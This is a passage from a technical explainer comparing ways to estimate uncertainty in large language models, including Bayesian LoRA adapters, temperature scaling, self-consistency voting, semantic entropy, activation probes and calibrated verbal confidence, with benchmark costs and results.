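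They report reducing expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 84% on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. They also train with label smoothing, which discourages extreme probabilities even without a posterior, so a fair comparison would train the ordinary adapter with the same smoothing.

### Perturbing only the normalisation offsets

An engineer can also put the uncertainty in the normalisation steps instead of the matrices. Each transformer layer rescales its token vectors twice, once before attention and once before the feed-forward part. Some designs then add a learned offset, b, to the rescaled vector. Models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3 have no such offsets, but an engineer can add them, starting at zero. With a bell curve on each number in these offsets, the example has 36 × 2 × 4,096 = 294,912 uncertain numbers.

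The next matrix, W, then computes

W (x + b) = W x + W b

so a random offset shifts the result by the same amount, W b, for every token. It can't change how strongly the matrix responds to a particular feature, as noise in the adapter can. The effect varies with the input only because later steps of the network are nonlinear.

This approach has the advantage of working on a pretrained model that has no adapter. As with dropout, all samples can share one fetch of the weights, but each still needs its own cache. The approach also needs a way to set the spread of the noise. A binary search like TFB's would find a level that doesn't make the answers much worse, but the resulting distribution would not be a posterior unless it were fitted to data.

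### Small distributions still need full passes

| What is uncertain | Extra numbers in the example |
|---|---|
| Every weight of the model | about 8 billion |
| The whole adapter, as an ensemble of ten | 34,504,704 |
| Every entry of A (BLoB) | 2,359,296 |
| Normalisation offsets | 294,912 |
| The strength of each direction (ScalaBL) | 576 |
| Whether each direction is on (switches) | 576 |
| One noise level for all layers (TFB) | 1 |

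The table counts one spread, or one probability, for each uncertain quantity. At 2 bytes each, BLoB's spreads take up 4.7 MB and ScalaBL's take up about 1 kilobyte, while the model takes up 16 GB. Even an ensemble of ten adapters takes up little storage.

Zhang and colleagues measured the time several methods take with Llama-3.1-8B on one Nvidia A40 GPU. They used ten samples per question for each Bayesian method. C-LoRA, like BaLoRA, uses additional modules to adjust the uncertainty to each input. These figures are for one of the smaller Winogrande training sets:

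| Method | Extra parameters | Time to train | Time to answer the test | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0 | 1,237 s | 104 s | 7.7 GB |
| BLoB | 2,129,920 | 1,316 s | 1,058 s | 8.2 GB |
| C-LoRA | 578,240 | 4,641 s | 715 s | 11.2 GB |
| Switches | 520 | 894 s | 810 s | 9.1 GB |

BLoB added only 6% to training time but took ten times as long to answer, as expected from ten separate passes. The switches needed 1/4,096 as many extra parameters as BLoB but reduced answering time by only 23%. On two other tasks, the reductions were 33% and 39%.

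Zhang and colleagues attribute their method's short training time to its sparsity. But the adapter makes up less than 0.1% of the model's weights, and during training the switches take values between 0 and 1, so the program skips hardly any arithmetic. Software differences seem a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues also describe the total time for training and evaluation as comparable to LoRA's. That total includes only one run through a test set, whereas a deployed model may answer millions of questions after a single training run.

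Replacing each switch with its learned probability lets the model answer each question in one pass. This takes about as long as ordinary LoRA, and the model remains competitive on calibration. Some of the benefit therefore comes from training with noise rather than from averaging predictions, and a provider can get that part without the extra passes.

Samplawski and colleagues measured the same costs on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with ten samples per question and four questions per batch. All the sampling methods were much slower than a single pass, and none was significantly faster than the others.

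Laplace-LoRA needed far more memory than the sampling methods, which used no more than an ordinary adapter, and the gap widened as the models grew. It was also slower than an ordinary adapter, even though it doesn't run a whole pass for each sample. A likely reason is the matrix J, which holds the slope of each score with respect to millions of adapter weights. Computing it requires working backwards through the network for every question, as in training.

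### Calibration compared with a single temperature

Most earlier tests of Bayesian adapters fine-tuned a model on a multiple-choice dataset and measured calibration on more questions of the same kind. Samplawski and colleagues argue that a model often has little to learn from these datasets. The 8-billion-parameter model got about 91% of the ARC-Challenge questions right both before and after fine-tuning. They write that Bayesian adaptation in such cases amounts to a "very expensive and complex in-distribution calibration process".

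Temperature scaling is much simpler and needs only one pass per query. With just 299 validation questions from ARC-Challenge, it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE on that benchmark from 0.079 to 0.028, while BLoB reached 0.030.

On Winogrande, the amount of training data made the largest difference. These are the NLL values for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Method | 160 puzzles | 640 puzzles | 2,558 puzzles | 10,234 puzzles |
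|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 3.03 | 2.61 | 1.42 | 0.36 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Dropout at test time | 2.99 | 2.37 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 2.54 | 1.80 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| TFB | 2.06 | 1.87 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| BLoB | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| ScalaBL | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

With 160 puzzles, BLoB, ScalaBL and Laplace-LoRA reduced the NLL by about three quarters or more, but so did temperature scaling. Dropout barely helped, and the ensemble helped only a little, despite ten training runs. Its members all start from the same pretrained model and see the same few puzzles, so they may make the same confident mistakes.

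At 10,234 puzzles, calibration still differed somewhat, with an ECE of 0.053 for the ordinary adapter, 0.035 for BLoB and 0.023 for ScalaBL. ScalaBL was better calibrated than the ordinary adapter but less accurate, at 82.5% compared with 85.9%.

Temperature scaling had an unusual advantage on Winogrande because the validation set contained 30,164 puzzles, nearly 190 times as many as the smallest training set. Anyone with that many labelled puzzles would do better to train on most of them. Training on 10,234 puzzles instead of 160 cut the ordinary adapter's NLL to 0.36, whereas rescaling cut it only to 0.64. Still, the ARC-Challenge result shows that temperature scaling can work with a few hundred examples. If someone has only 160 labels in total, a Bayesian adapter can train on all of them, while temperature scaling requires setting some aside.

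A model can also be well calibrated without having learned the task. With 640 puzzles, BLoB gave the smallest Qwen3 model an ECE of 0.016, against 0.40 for the ordinary adapter. But on puzzles with two options, its accuracy was only 50.1%, against 57.4% for the ordinary adapter. BLoB's NLL was 0.694, almost exactly what a model gets by assigning 50% to each option every time. The model was well calibrated because it was guessing and its probabilities reflected that. Presumably the pull towards the prior outweighed the weak signal from the data.

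Laplace-LoRA sometimes lowered the model's confidence too much. On ARC-Challenge, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 88% of the questions correctly but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.43, which suggests an average confidence of around 45%. A user who relied on those confidence scores would discard many correct answers.

Larger models had less overconfidence to correct. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the ordinary adapter's ECE was 0.21 on the smallest model and 0.05 on the largest. BLoB lowered these errors to 0.05 and 0.025, so its improvement shrank from about 16 percentage points to 2, but each query still needed ten passes.

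### Unfamiliar questions

The usual argument for a Bayesian adapter over a fixed temperature is that the adapter should handle unfamiliar inputs better. A temperature that suits one kind of question may not suit another, and Lin and colleagues note that corrections applied after training often work less well when the data change.

Samplawski and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on OpenBookQA and then asking them questions from five harder subjects, including chemistry and physics. For the smallest model, the ordinary adapter's ECE averaged 0.31 across the five subjects. BLoB reduced this to 0.137 and temperature scaling to 0.142. BLoB did better in three subjects and temperature scaling in two, so the change of subject gave the Bayesian method no clear advantage. Temperature scaling was also competitive on the noisy medical images described earlier.

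Zhang and colleagues ran a comparable test with Llama-3.1-8B and found larger improvements over ordinary fine-tuning. On college physics questions, the ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.15 with their switches and to 0.12 with BLoB. They didn't compare against temperature scaling, so we can't tell from their results whether a single temperature would have done as well. An error of 12 to 15 percentage points is still large for a system that has to decide when to defer to a human.

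### Choosing what to label

The Bayesian adapters had a clearer advantage in active learning, where the model's uncertainty decides which examples a person labels next. Samplawski and colleagues used a task in which the model sees a graph and picks the matching equation from four options. The procedure began with ten labelled examples and repeated these steps:

1. Train a new adapter on the examples labelled so far.
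2. Draw 1,000 unlabelled examples at random and score the model's uncertainty about each.
3. Obtain labels for the ten with the highest scores and add them to the training set.

The point estimates used the entropy of their predictions as the score, and the Bayesian adapters used the disagreement among their samples. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a better NLL than the point estimates. ScalaBL did especially well, while BLoB did only about as well as dropout. This ranking differed from the one in the calibration tests. Samplawski also worked on ScalaBL, so an independent replication would be useful.

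The comparison changes two things at once, because a Bayesian adapter both picks different examples and learns differently from a small training set. The Winogrande results show that the difference in learning alone can improve NLL. To separate the two effects, one could train every kind of adapter on the same examples, chosen by a single method.

Extra computation matters less here than in a chatbot, because nobody is waiting for an answer. Scoring 1,000 examples with ten samples takes 10,000 passes instead of 1,000, which is 900 extra passes for each of the ten labels. If each example is 300 tokens long, an H100 running at full speed needs about 4.4 seconds for those 900 passes. At the earlier rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about a quarter of a cent per label. Even if the software ran ten times more slowly, the extra computation would still cost much less than a radiologist's time.

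### What the adapter's uncertainty leaves out

Since W₀ stays fixed, an adapter's distribution covers only what the model learned in fine-tuning. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 500 yes-or-no questions about X-rays, and the model is then asked whether an obscure medieval town had a mint. All ten samples share the same pretrained weights, including anything those weights encode about the town. The samples may still disagree, because random changes to the adapter affect the whole network, and a weakly supported answer flips more easily than a strongly supported one. But the size of those changes depends on the X-ray questions, which contain no evidence about medieval towns, so all ten samples may repeat a confident error from the original training.

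The shape of the adapter restricts the uncertainty further. With ScalaBL and with switches, the random numbers act on Ax, the eight numbers produced by multiplying a layer's input x by the matrix A. When Ax is zero, every draw produces the same output from that layer. Since A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, inputs can vary in at least 4,088 independent directions without changing Ax. Two inputs that differ only in those directions get the same amount of noise from that adapter, even if one is familiar and the other isn't.

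Coscia and colleagues' formula implies that BaLoRA can be uncertain even when Ax is zero, although they write that it too has no uncertainty in that case. If a row of A is (1, 1) and the input is (1, −1), the row's output is 0, but its variance is 2α. The variance disappears only if the input is zero wherever the row has a nonzero entry. BLoB likewise adds noise to the output for almost any input. In both methods, though, the noise must pass through B, so it can change each layer's output in only eight directions.

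Some evidence covers facts that a model learned before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B trivia questions with free-form answers and used agreement among the sampled answers as the confidence score. A correct answer got a higher score than a wrong one 82.1% of the time with the switches and 81.9% with BLoB, a difference well within the variation between runs. Chance is 50%, so disagreement among adapters can indicate doubtful facts. But the comparison included only Bayesian adapters. An ordinary adapter can also produce varied answers through token sampling, and the test doesn't show how much better the weight samples are than that.

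Uneven training data can produce errors that no method in the benchmark corrected. Samplawski and colleagues trained models to compute the output of a logic circuit, given as either a text-character diagram or an equivalent formula. Models trained on diagrams could also handle formulas, but models trained on formulas did poorly on diagrams. A distribution over the adapter can lower the model's confidence in such a case, but it can't give the model a skill it didn't learn in training.

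Keeping the pretrained weights fixed matters less when the model can learn the relevant knowledge only from fine-tuning. If the hospital has its own rule for when an X-ray needs a second reader, the model can learn it only from the 500 examples. When those examples fit several versions of the rule, the adapter is the right place to represent the uncertainty, and samples from it can give different answers where those versions differ.

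## What can be learned from sampling several answers?

Bayesian adapters change the weights between samples. A simpler method is to keep the weights fixed, ask one model the same question S times and measure how much the answers agree. This needs no training and no access to the weights, so it works on commercial models that only return text. A GPU with spare capacity can generate the answers efficiently as one batch.

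How much the answers vary depends on the temperature, so unanimous answers mean little unless one knows what it was. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%. At a temperature of 1, ten sampled answers are all "yes" about 35% of the time. At 0.5, the probability of "yes" rises to 98.8%, and all ten are "yes" 88% of the time. Near zero, the system always picks the most likely token, so all ten answers are the same.

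### Voting on the answer

In self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model writes out its reasoning S times and the system keeps the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual temperature as 0.7 to 1. It also reports that, in an early test, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

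Voting works when the errors scatter. If the correct answer comes up 30% of the time and seven wrong ones come up 10% each, a large vote almost always picks the correct one. But if a single wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, a large vote almost always picks that instead. With only two possible answers, the chance that the vote is right changes as follows:

| Chance that one answer is right | Vote of 3 | Vote of 11 | Vote of 101 |
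|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

Accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, as the guide describes, only if the correct answer is the most common one. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that on newer models the gains level off early and accuracy sometimes falls at high sample counts. It attributes the falls to noise on problems the models could already solve, but questions like those in the bottom row would have the same effect. Very small votes can also lower accuracy. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a vote of three reduced it by 0.2 points on Winogrande and 2.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while roughly tripling the cost. Reliable gains often take 10 to 40 samples.

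Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each of 198 GPQA questions from two small, older models. Voting raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose because the gains were larger, though fewer. A question counts as harmed even if voting only cuts the chance of a correct answer from 10% to zero, and a test this hard has many such questions. Llama's accuracy was also close to the 25% it would get by guessing.

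### Grouping answers by meaning

A vote needs answers that match exactly, such as numbers or letters. In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning before they measure disagreement. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model judges whether they do. The semantic entropy is then

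SE = − Σ P(c) log₂ P(c)

where c runs over the groups. In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of the answers that fall in group c. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked in which century a medieval town opened its mint:

| Meaning | Answers | Share | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thirteenth century | 7 | 0.7 | 0.360 |
| The twelfth century | 2 | 0.2 | 0.464 |
| The town had no mint | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |

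The total is about 1.16 bits. If all ten answers had the same meaning, the total would be zero. In both cases, counting each distinct wording as a separate answer would give 3.32 bits if all ten were worded differently. A fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model gave to its text, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counting worked about as well.

The result depends on how the judge groups the answers. In one example, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The judge put them in different groups, so a correct answer looked doubtful.

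### What the comparisons add

Ten answers form 45 pairs, and comparing each pair takes two checks, one in each direction. Farquhar and colleagues usually need fewer comparisons, because they compare a new answer with only one member of each existing group. Groups of 7, 2 and 1 take between 11 and 23 comparisons, depending on the order in which the groups appear. If all ten answers differ in meaning, all 45 comparisons are needed, so the questions with the most uncertain answers require the most checking.

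Grouping short answers can take more arithmetic than generating them. Suppose the question and each answer are 25 tokens long, about the average answer length in the study. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4.4 trillion operations to generate ten answers. One of the judges tested in the study has 1.5 billion parameters and would read about 100 tokens per check, so 90 checks take 27 trillion operations. On an otherwise idle H100, though, the checks take less than 30 ms as a batch, while generating the answers takes about 120 ms, because prefill takes less time per token than decoding. The study's main results used GPT-3.5 as the judge, which presumably takes more computation.

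Semantic entropy was tested on five sets of questions with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, all since superseded. Each model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and once at 0.1 to give its actual answer. The results were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and entropy computed without grouping averaged 0.691, where 0.5 is chance.

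Longer texts need more work, since a paragraph can be right about one thing and wrong about another. The researchers split biographies written by GPT-4 into claims and, for each claim, had a model write several questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then gave three new answers to every question. A biography with 20 claims and two questions per claim would need 120 further answers.

### Newer models and smaller samples

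*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 ways of estimating uncertainty. On Qwen3-1.7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 on trivia questions but only 0.46 on GSM8K. The model had to answer the maths problems without writing out any reasoning, and judging by its other scores, it got only about 2% right. The GSM8K result is therefore weak evidence about tasks that a model can do.

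The two methods with the best overall rank also sample several answers, but they score how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into strict groups. On Qwen3-1.7B, their AUROCs were almost identical to semantic entropy's. Their calibration error on trivia was lower, at 0.50 compared with 0.66, but 0.50 is still very poor. The probability of a single answer, which needs no extra samples, ranked second overall.

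*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) presents a method meant to get the same information from fewer answers. Counting works badly with small samples because two matching answers give an entropy of zero, the same as ten. The method puts a probability distribution over the unknown shares of the different meanings. With three possible meanings and a prior that treats all divisions among them as equally likely, two matching answers give an expected entropy of 1.13 bits and ten give 0.68.

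Their method also uses the probability of each generated text. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, then the meaning "Paris" must have at least that probability, even if the system has drawn only one answer. These are AUROCs for two of the models, on trivia questions and on questions people typed into Google:

| Model | Questions | Two answers, counting | Two answers, Bayesian | Five answers, counting | Five answers, Bayesian |
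|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Trivia | 0.699 | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Google | 0.640 | 0.728 | 0.732 | 0.760 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Trivia | 0.638 | 0.682 | 0.688 | 0.691 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Google | 0.647 | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.780 |

The advantage is largest with two answers and mostly small with five. The method can also keep drawing answers until its estimate of the entropy is precise enough, which gives hard questions more samples. Ciosek and colleagues report that it then needs 59% as many samples as the original method for the same AUROC, or about six answers instead of ten. This reduces the number of pairs of answers from 45 to at most 15. The method needs some practice questions, 200 in their tests, to estimate how many meanings the answers will have.

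Although the method is Bayesian, the model's weights remain point estimates. The distribution describes the further answers that the same model would give.

Bahuguna tested a simpler voting rule that draws eight answers, stops if at least six agree and otherwise draws the full 64. For Qwen, this used about 40 samples per question on average and reached 36.8% accuracy, practically the same as always drawing 64. *ShED-HD* (2025) describes probes meant to avoid sampling altogether by predicting semantic entropy from the internal activations behind a single answer.

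### Ten copies of the same mistake

Ten answers sampled from one set of weights are ten draws from the same distribution. More draws give a more precise estimate of that distribution, but they don't show whether other weights would fit the training data equally well. Ou and colleagues therefore separate uncertainty in the decoding process, which repeated sampling measures, from uncertainty in the parameters.

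In the earlier example of the coin and the medieval town, two equally plausible weight settings disagree about whether the town had a mint. A deployed model uses only one of them, say the one that assigns "yes" a probability of 95%. Ten sampled answers about the coin split roughly evenly, but there is a 60% chance that all ten answers about the mint are "yes". Sampling therefore reveals the uncertainty about the coin but often misses the uncertainty about the town, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

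Raising the temperature doesn't help, because it spreads out the output without adding any new hypothesis about the town. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "yes" for the mint falls from 95% to 81%, but so does the probability of any other yes-or-no answer to which the model gives 95%, including well-supported ones.

When a model reasons before answering, a random choice early on can lead it to a different conclusion. These differences can be informative, but the model may be equally confident in each conclusion. Bahuguna looked at Qwen answers that differed from the most common answer to the same question. In the median case, the model's odds for the letter it chose over the next-best option were more than 700 million to one.

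In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats in all 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. On two sets of factual questions, these errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer.

Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were consistent. Part of this drop comes from how the researchers selected the consistent errors. They chose errors on which all the samples agreed, so the semantic entropy of these errors is zero by definition, and correct answers can only have equal or higher entropy. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 also produces more agreement than the temperature of 1 used by Farquhar and colleagues. Still, the finding about model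 size doesn't depend on this selection effect, and suggests that sampling will detect a shrinking share of errors as models improve.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method targets confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They acknowledge that it does not address answers that are confidently wrong because training systematically produced dangerous behaviour or misleading statements. These are among the failures that alignment researchers most want to detect.

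### Does agreement predict errors well enough?

A warning signal can arguably be useful without measuring epistemic uncertainty. A model that has seen little about a subject often spreads its probability over several plausible answers, so disagreement and ignorance tend to occur together. The signal's AUROC of 0.79 is well above chance, and computing the signal requires no labelled examples.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and a person checks the 200 with the least agreement. If the agreement scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.79 means the person finds about 100 of the errors. Checking 200 answers at random would find about 40. The error rate among the unchecked answers falls from 20% to 12.5%, which is useful for a research assistant but not enough for a system that acts without supervision.

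How much agreement reveals also depends on the model. In Bahuguna's test, these were the shares of questions on which the most common answer was right:

| Share of samples giving the most common answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to under 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to under 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% or more | 52.5% | 28.6% |

High agreement meant something for Qwen, although nearly half of those answers were still wrong. For Llama it meant nothing.

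Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but many of the remaining ones are consistent. Bahuguna cites a 2026 paper by Zhang and others, who tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. Both models answered about 90% correctly. Zhang and others reworded each question several times instead of resampling the answer, and 60% of all the errors had a consistency of at least 0.8. A reviewer who checked only the less consistent answers would miss these errors, which include the about 47% of all errors that were identical under every rewording.

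A second model can catch some of the errors that a model repeats across samples. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. This check requires running another model, whose different weights provide the alternative hypotheses that resampling lacks. But Zhang and others found that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently wrong on the same questions 3.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it appears.

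## Can one pass through the model report its uncertainty?

Sampling answers, drawing adapters and consulting a second model all add passes through a large network. But a single pass already produces a probability for every token and thousands of intermediate numbers, and several methods try to estimate uncertainty from these. Ou and colleagues generally rate the resource needs of these methods as low if they work on a finished model and high if they require training or fine-tuning.

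### Token probabilities and one temperature

The simplest measure is the probability of the token the model chose, which needs no extra computation. Eusebi and colleagues tested it on nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and five sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared only answers within the same band of confidence, which makes the test hard. Within every band except the highest, the probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6, close to chance.

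Temperature scaling corrects the overall level of confidence. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the network's scores for the possible answers, the corrected probability of answer i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The same T controls the randomness of sampled text, but here it changes only the reported probability. An engineer runs the model on a few hundred labelled questions that it did not train on and picks the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood. After that, each query needs one extra division per score.

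Suppose a model gives 95% to its answer on every yes-or-no question in the labelled set, and 80% of the answers are right. A probability of 95% corresponds to a score difference of 2.94 between the two options, and 80% corresponds to 1.39. The best T is therefore 2.94 / 1.39, or 2.12. With this T, the provider reports 90% when the model gives an answer 99%, and 60% when the model gives it 70%.

A single temperature did about as well as Bayesian adapters in several of the calibration tests described earlier. But with two answer options, it leaves the confidence ranking unchanged, so it can't move a doubtful answer below a reliable one. A reviewer who checks the least confident tenth gets the same answers before and after the correction. The temperature also depends on the labelled questions used to fit it. If it lowers 95% confidence to 80%, the provider will still report 80% on a new subject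 where only 60% of those answers are correct.

### The same output for a coin and a town

In the earlier example, two equally plausible weight settings both gave 50% for a fair coin but gave 95% and 5% for the medieval town's mint, a disagreement of 0.71 bits.

A provider might train one network to reproduce the average of the two settings. The network then outputs 50% for both questions, which doesn't show whether the settings disagreed. Dividing the scores by a temperature leaves both at 50%, and any more elaborate correction to the output must also give the two questions the same result, because it starts from the same number.

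Deploying the first setting alone with a temperature doesn't help either, because the temperature lowers a 95% probability for the town exactly as much as a 95% probability for a well-documented fact.

To tell such questions apart, a method needs something besides the output, such as the network's internal activations, a distribution over some of its weights, or other models.

### Probes on internal activations

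A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict some property of the answer, usually whether it is wrong. The model itself stays unchanged. Many probes use activations from a single layer, but Eusebi and colleagues track how the answer develops across layers.

Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward part that adds a vector to the running representation of the text. Call the vector from layer k m_k, and let

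s_k = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k

be the sum of these vectors up to that layer. The sums trace a path that ends at s_L after the last layer. The researchers describe each step of the path with eleven geometric features, such as the size of the step, whether it continues in the direction of the previous one, and whether it points towards the endpoint. One feature divides the distance covered so far by the length of the path. It equals 1 for a straight path and approaches 0 when the steps cancel each other out.

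A logistic regression turns these features into a probability of error. It uses each feature twice, once alone and once multiplied by the model's confidence, because an abrupt turn can mean something different when confidence is high than when it is low. With 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, computing the features takes a few million operations, compared with about 16 billion for an 8-billion-parameter model to process one token.

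The researchers scored the results by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, they sort the answers from most to least confident, find the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and average these rates. Lower is better, and a useless confidence score gives roughly the model's overall error rate. These are some of the results, multiplied by 100:

| Model | Questions | Token probability | Eleven features | All activations |
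|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU (exam questions) | 50.5 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HaluSum (summaries) | 42.2 | 21.1 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CosmosQA (reading) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MMLU (exam questions) | 11.1 | 10.9 | 10.7 |

The probe did better than the token probability in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset, and lost the other four by at most 0.2 points. The gains were largest where the token probability performed worst. On HaluSum, a larger probe that used the full activations did even better, so the eleven features leave out some of the available information.

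A probe needs labelled answers from the model it monitors. Fitting and tuning used 8,000 of the 10,000 questions in each dataset. The signs of error also vary by task. On HaluSum, wrong answers from Qwen2.5-14B tended to involve a large, late update that departed from what earlier layers had built up, while on CosmosQA they tended to involve a sideways drift in the middle layers. When tested on a dataset left out of its training, the probe beat the token probability in only some cases.

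Even a perfect error probe would not distinguish the coin question from the town question. If each answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, 50% is the correct prediction for both. A probe could learn the difference because the two questions produce different activations, but it would have to be trained to predict disagreement scores instead of right-or-wrong labels.

### Confidence stated in words

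A model can also write its confidence after the answer, as in "I am 70% sure". Ou and colleagues object that a confidence obtained by prompting alone mixes uncertainty about the answer with variation caused by the prompt. Reinforcement learning can instead train the model to base its stated confidence on whether its answers turn out to be correct.

Let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the stated confidence. One suitable reward is

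R = y − (c − y)²

The second part is the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). If the model is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question, stating 100% confidence gives an average penalty of 0.30, while stating 70% gives 0.21, the lowest possible average.

The first part is also necessary, because with only the penalty, the model could earn the highest reward by giving a plainly wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With both parts, a model that gives an answer with probability p of being right, and states p as its confidence, earns p² on average. It therefore earns more on average by giving a more accurate answer.

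Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with this kind of reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the model's expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training that rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy was about the same with both rewards. Calibration was considerably worse on question sets outside the training data, but the new reward still improved it there.

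Generating ten extra tokens takes about 50 ms in the earlier example of one user on an H100, and the report takes longer if the model first reasons about its uncertainty. Training takes more resources and needs many questions whose answers a program or person can check. For essays, plans and judgements about what a user wants, there is often no agreed y to use in the reward.

### Uncertainty in the last layer

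A Bayesian last layer keeps most of the network as a point estimate and puts a distribution on its final matrix. Let φ(x) be the vector that reaches this matrix for input x. If the weights for one output follow a bell curve with covariance Σ, the output's variance is

φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x)

This formula replaces sampling. Suppose the vector has two features, each with a weight whose prior variance is 1, and the network has 99 training examples with features (1, 0) and a noise variance of 1. The data reduce the variance of the first weight to 1/100 and leave the second at 1. The output variance is then 0.01 for a new input with features (1, 0) and 1 for a new input with features (0, 1).

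With 4,096 features and one covariance matrix shared by all outputs, the method stores 16.8 million numbers and needs about 34 million operations per token, or 0.2% of the model's own computation. In the image test by Shen and colleagues described earlier, a last-layer Laplace approximation improved calibration much less than dropout or IVON did.

The calculation underestimates uncertainty when the frozen layers give an unfamiliar input the same features as familiar ones. If a cat-and-dog network gives a picture of a pizza the features (1, 0), the variance is 0.01, the same as if the network had been trained on 99 pictures of pizza.

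Epistemic neural networks let the output depend on a random input as well. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, attach a small network called an epinet to an ordinary one:

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ(φ(x), z)

Here μ is the ordinary network's output, σ is the epinet and z is a random vector. Each value of z acts as a different ensemble member. The large network runs once and only the epinet runs for each z, so a hundred draws from an epinet with a million weights take about 200 million operations. Part of the epinet is a fixed random function. Training adjusts the rest to cancel it out where there are data, so the output still varies with z where there are none.

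Osband and colleagues report that an epinet can outperform ensembles of hundreds of networks with far less computation. In a 2022 experiment on BERT, an older text classifier, fine-tuning needed half as much data to reach the same performance when the examples were chosen using an epinet. But an epinet built on φ(x), like a Bayesian last layer, can't distinguish new inputs from old ones if the frozen layers don't.

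### Passing means and variances through the layers

Moment propagation extends the idea to several layers. It calculates the mean and variance of each intermediate number and passes both to the next layer, instead of repeatedly sampling weights and running the network.

For a linear layer whose weights are independent of its inputs, the mean output is the mean weights times the mean input, and the variance has a similar exact formula. A common nonlinear step, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If its input follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its mean output is

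μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · ϕ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the probability that a standard bell curve falls below the given value and ϕ is the height of the curve there. With μ = 0 and σ = 1 the mean is 0.40, whereas a point estimate of 0 would give 0. The uncertainty shifts the average because ReLU removes only the negative half.

Jing, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Kalman Bayesian Transformer*, apply this method to fine-tuning. They freeze a transformer up to its final linear part and replace that part with a small Bayesian network. They train it with updates adapted from the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. If the network predicts 2 with variance 3 and the target is 6 with noise variance 1, the updated estimate moves three-quarters of the way, to 5, and its variance falls to 0.75. The algorithm passes such corrections back through the layers to the weights.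 Each posterior becomes the prior for the next example, so the method can discard an example after using it once.

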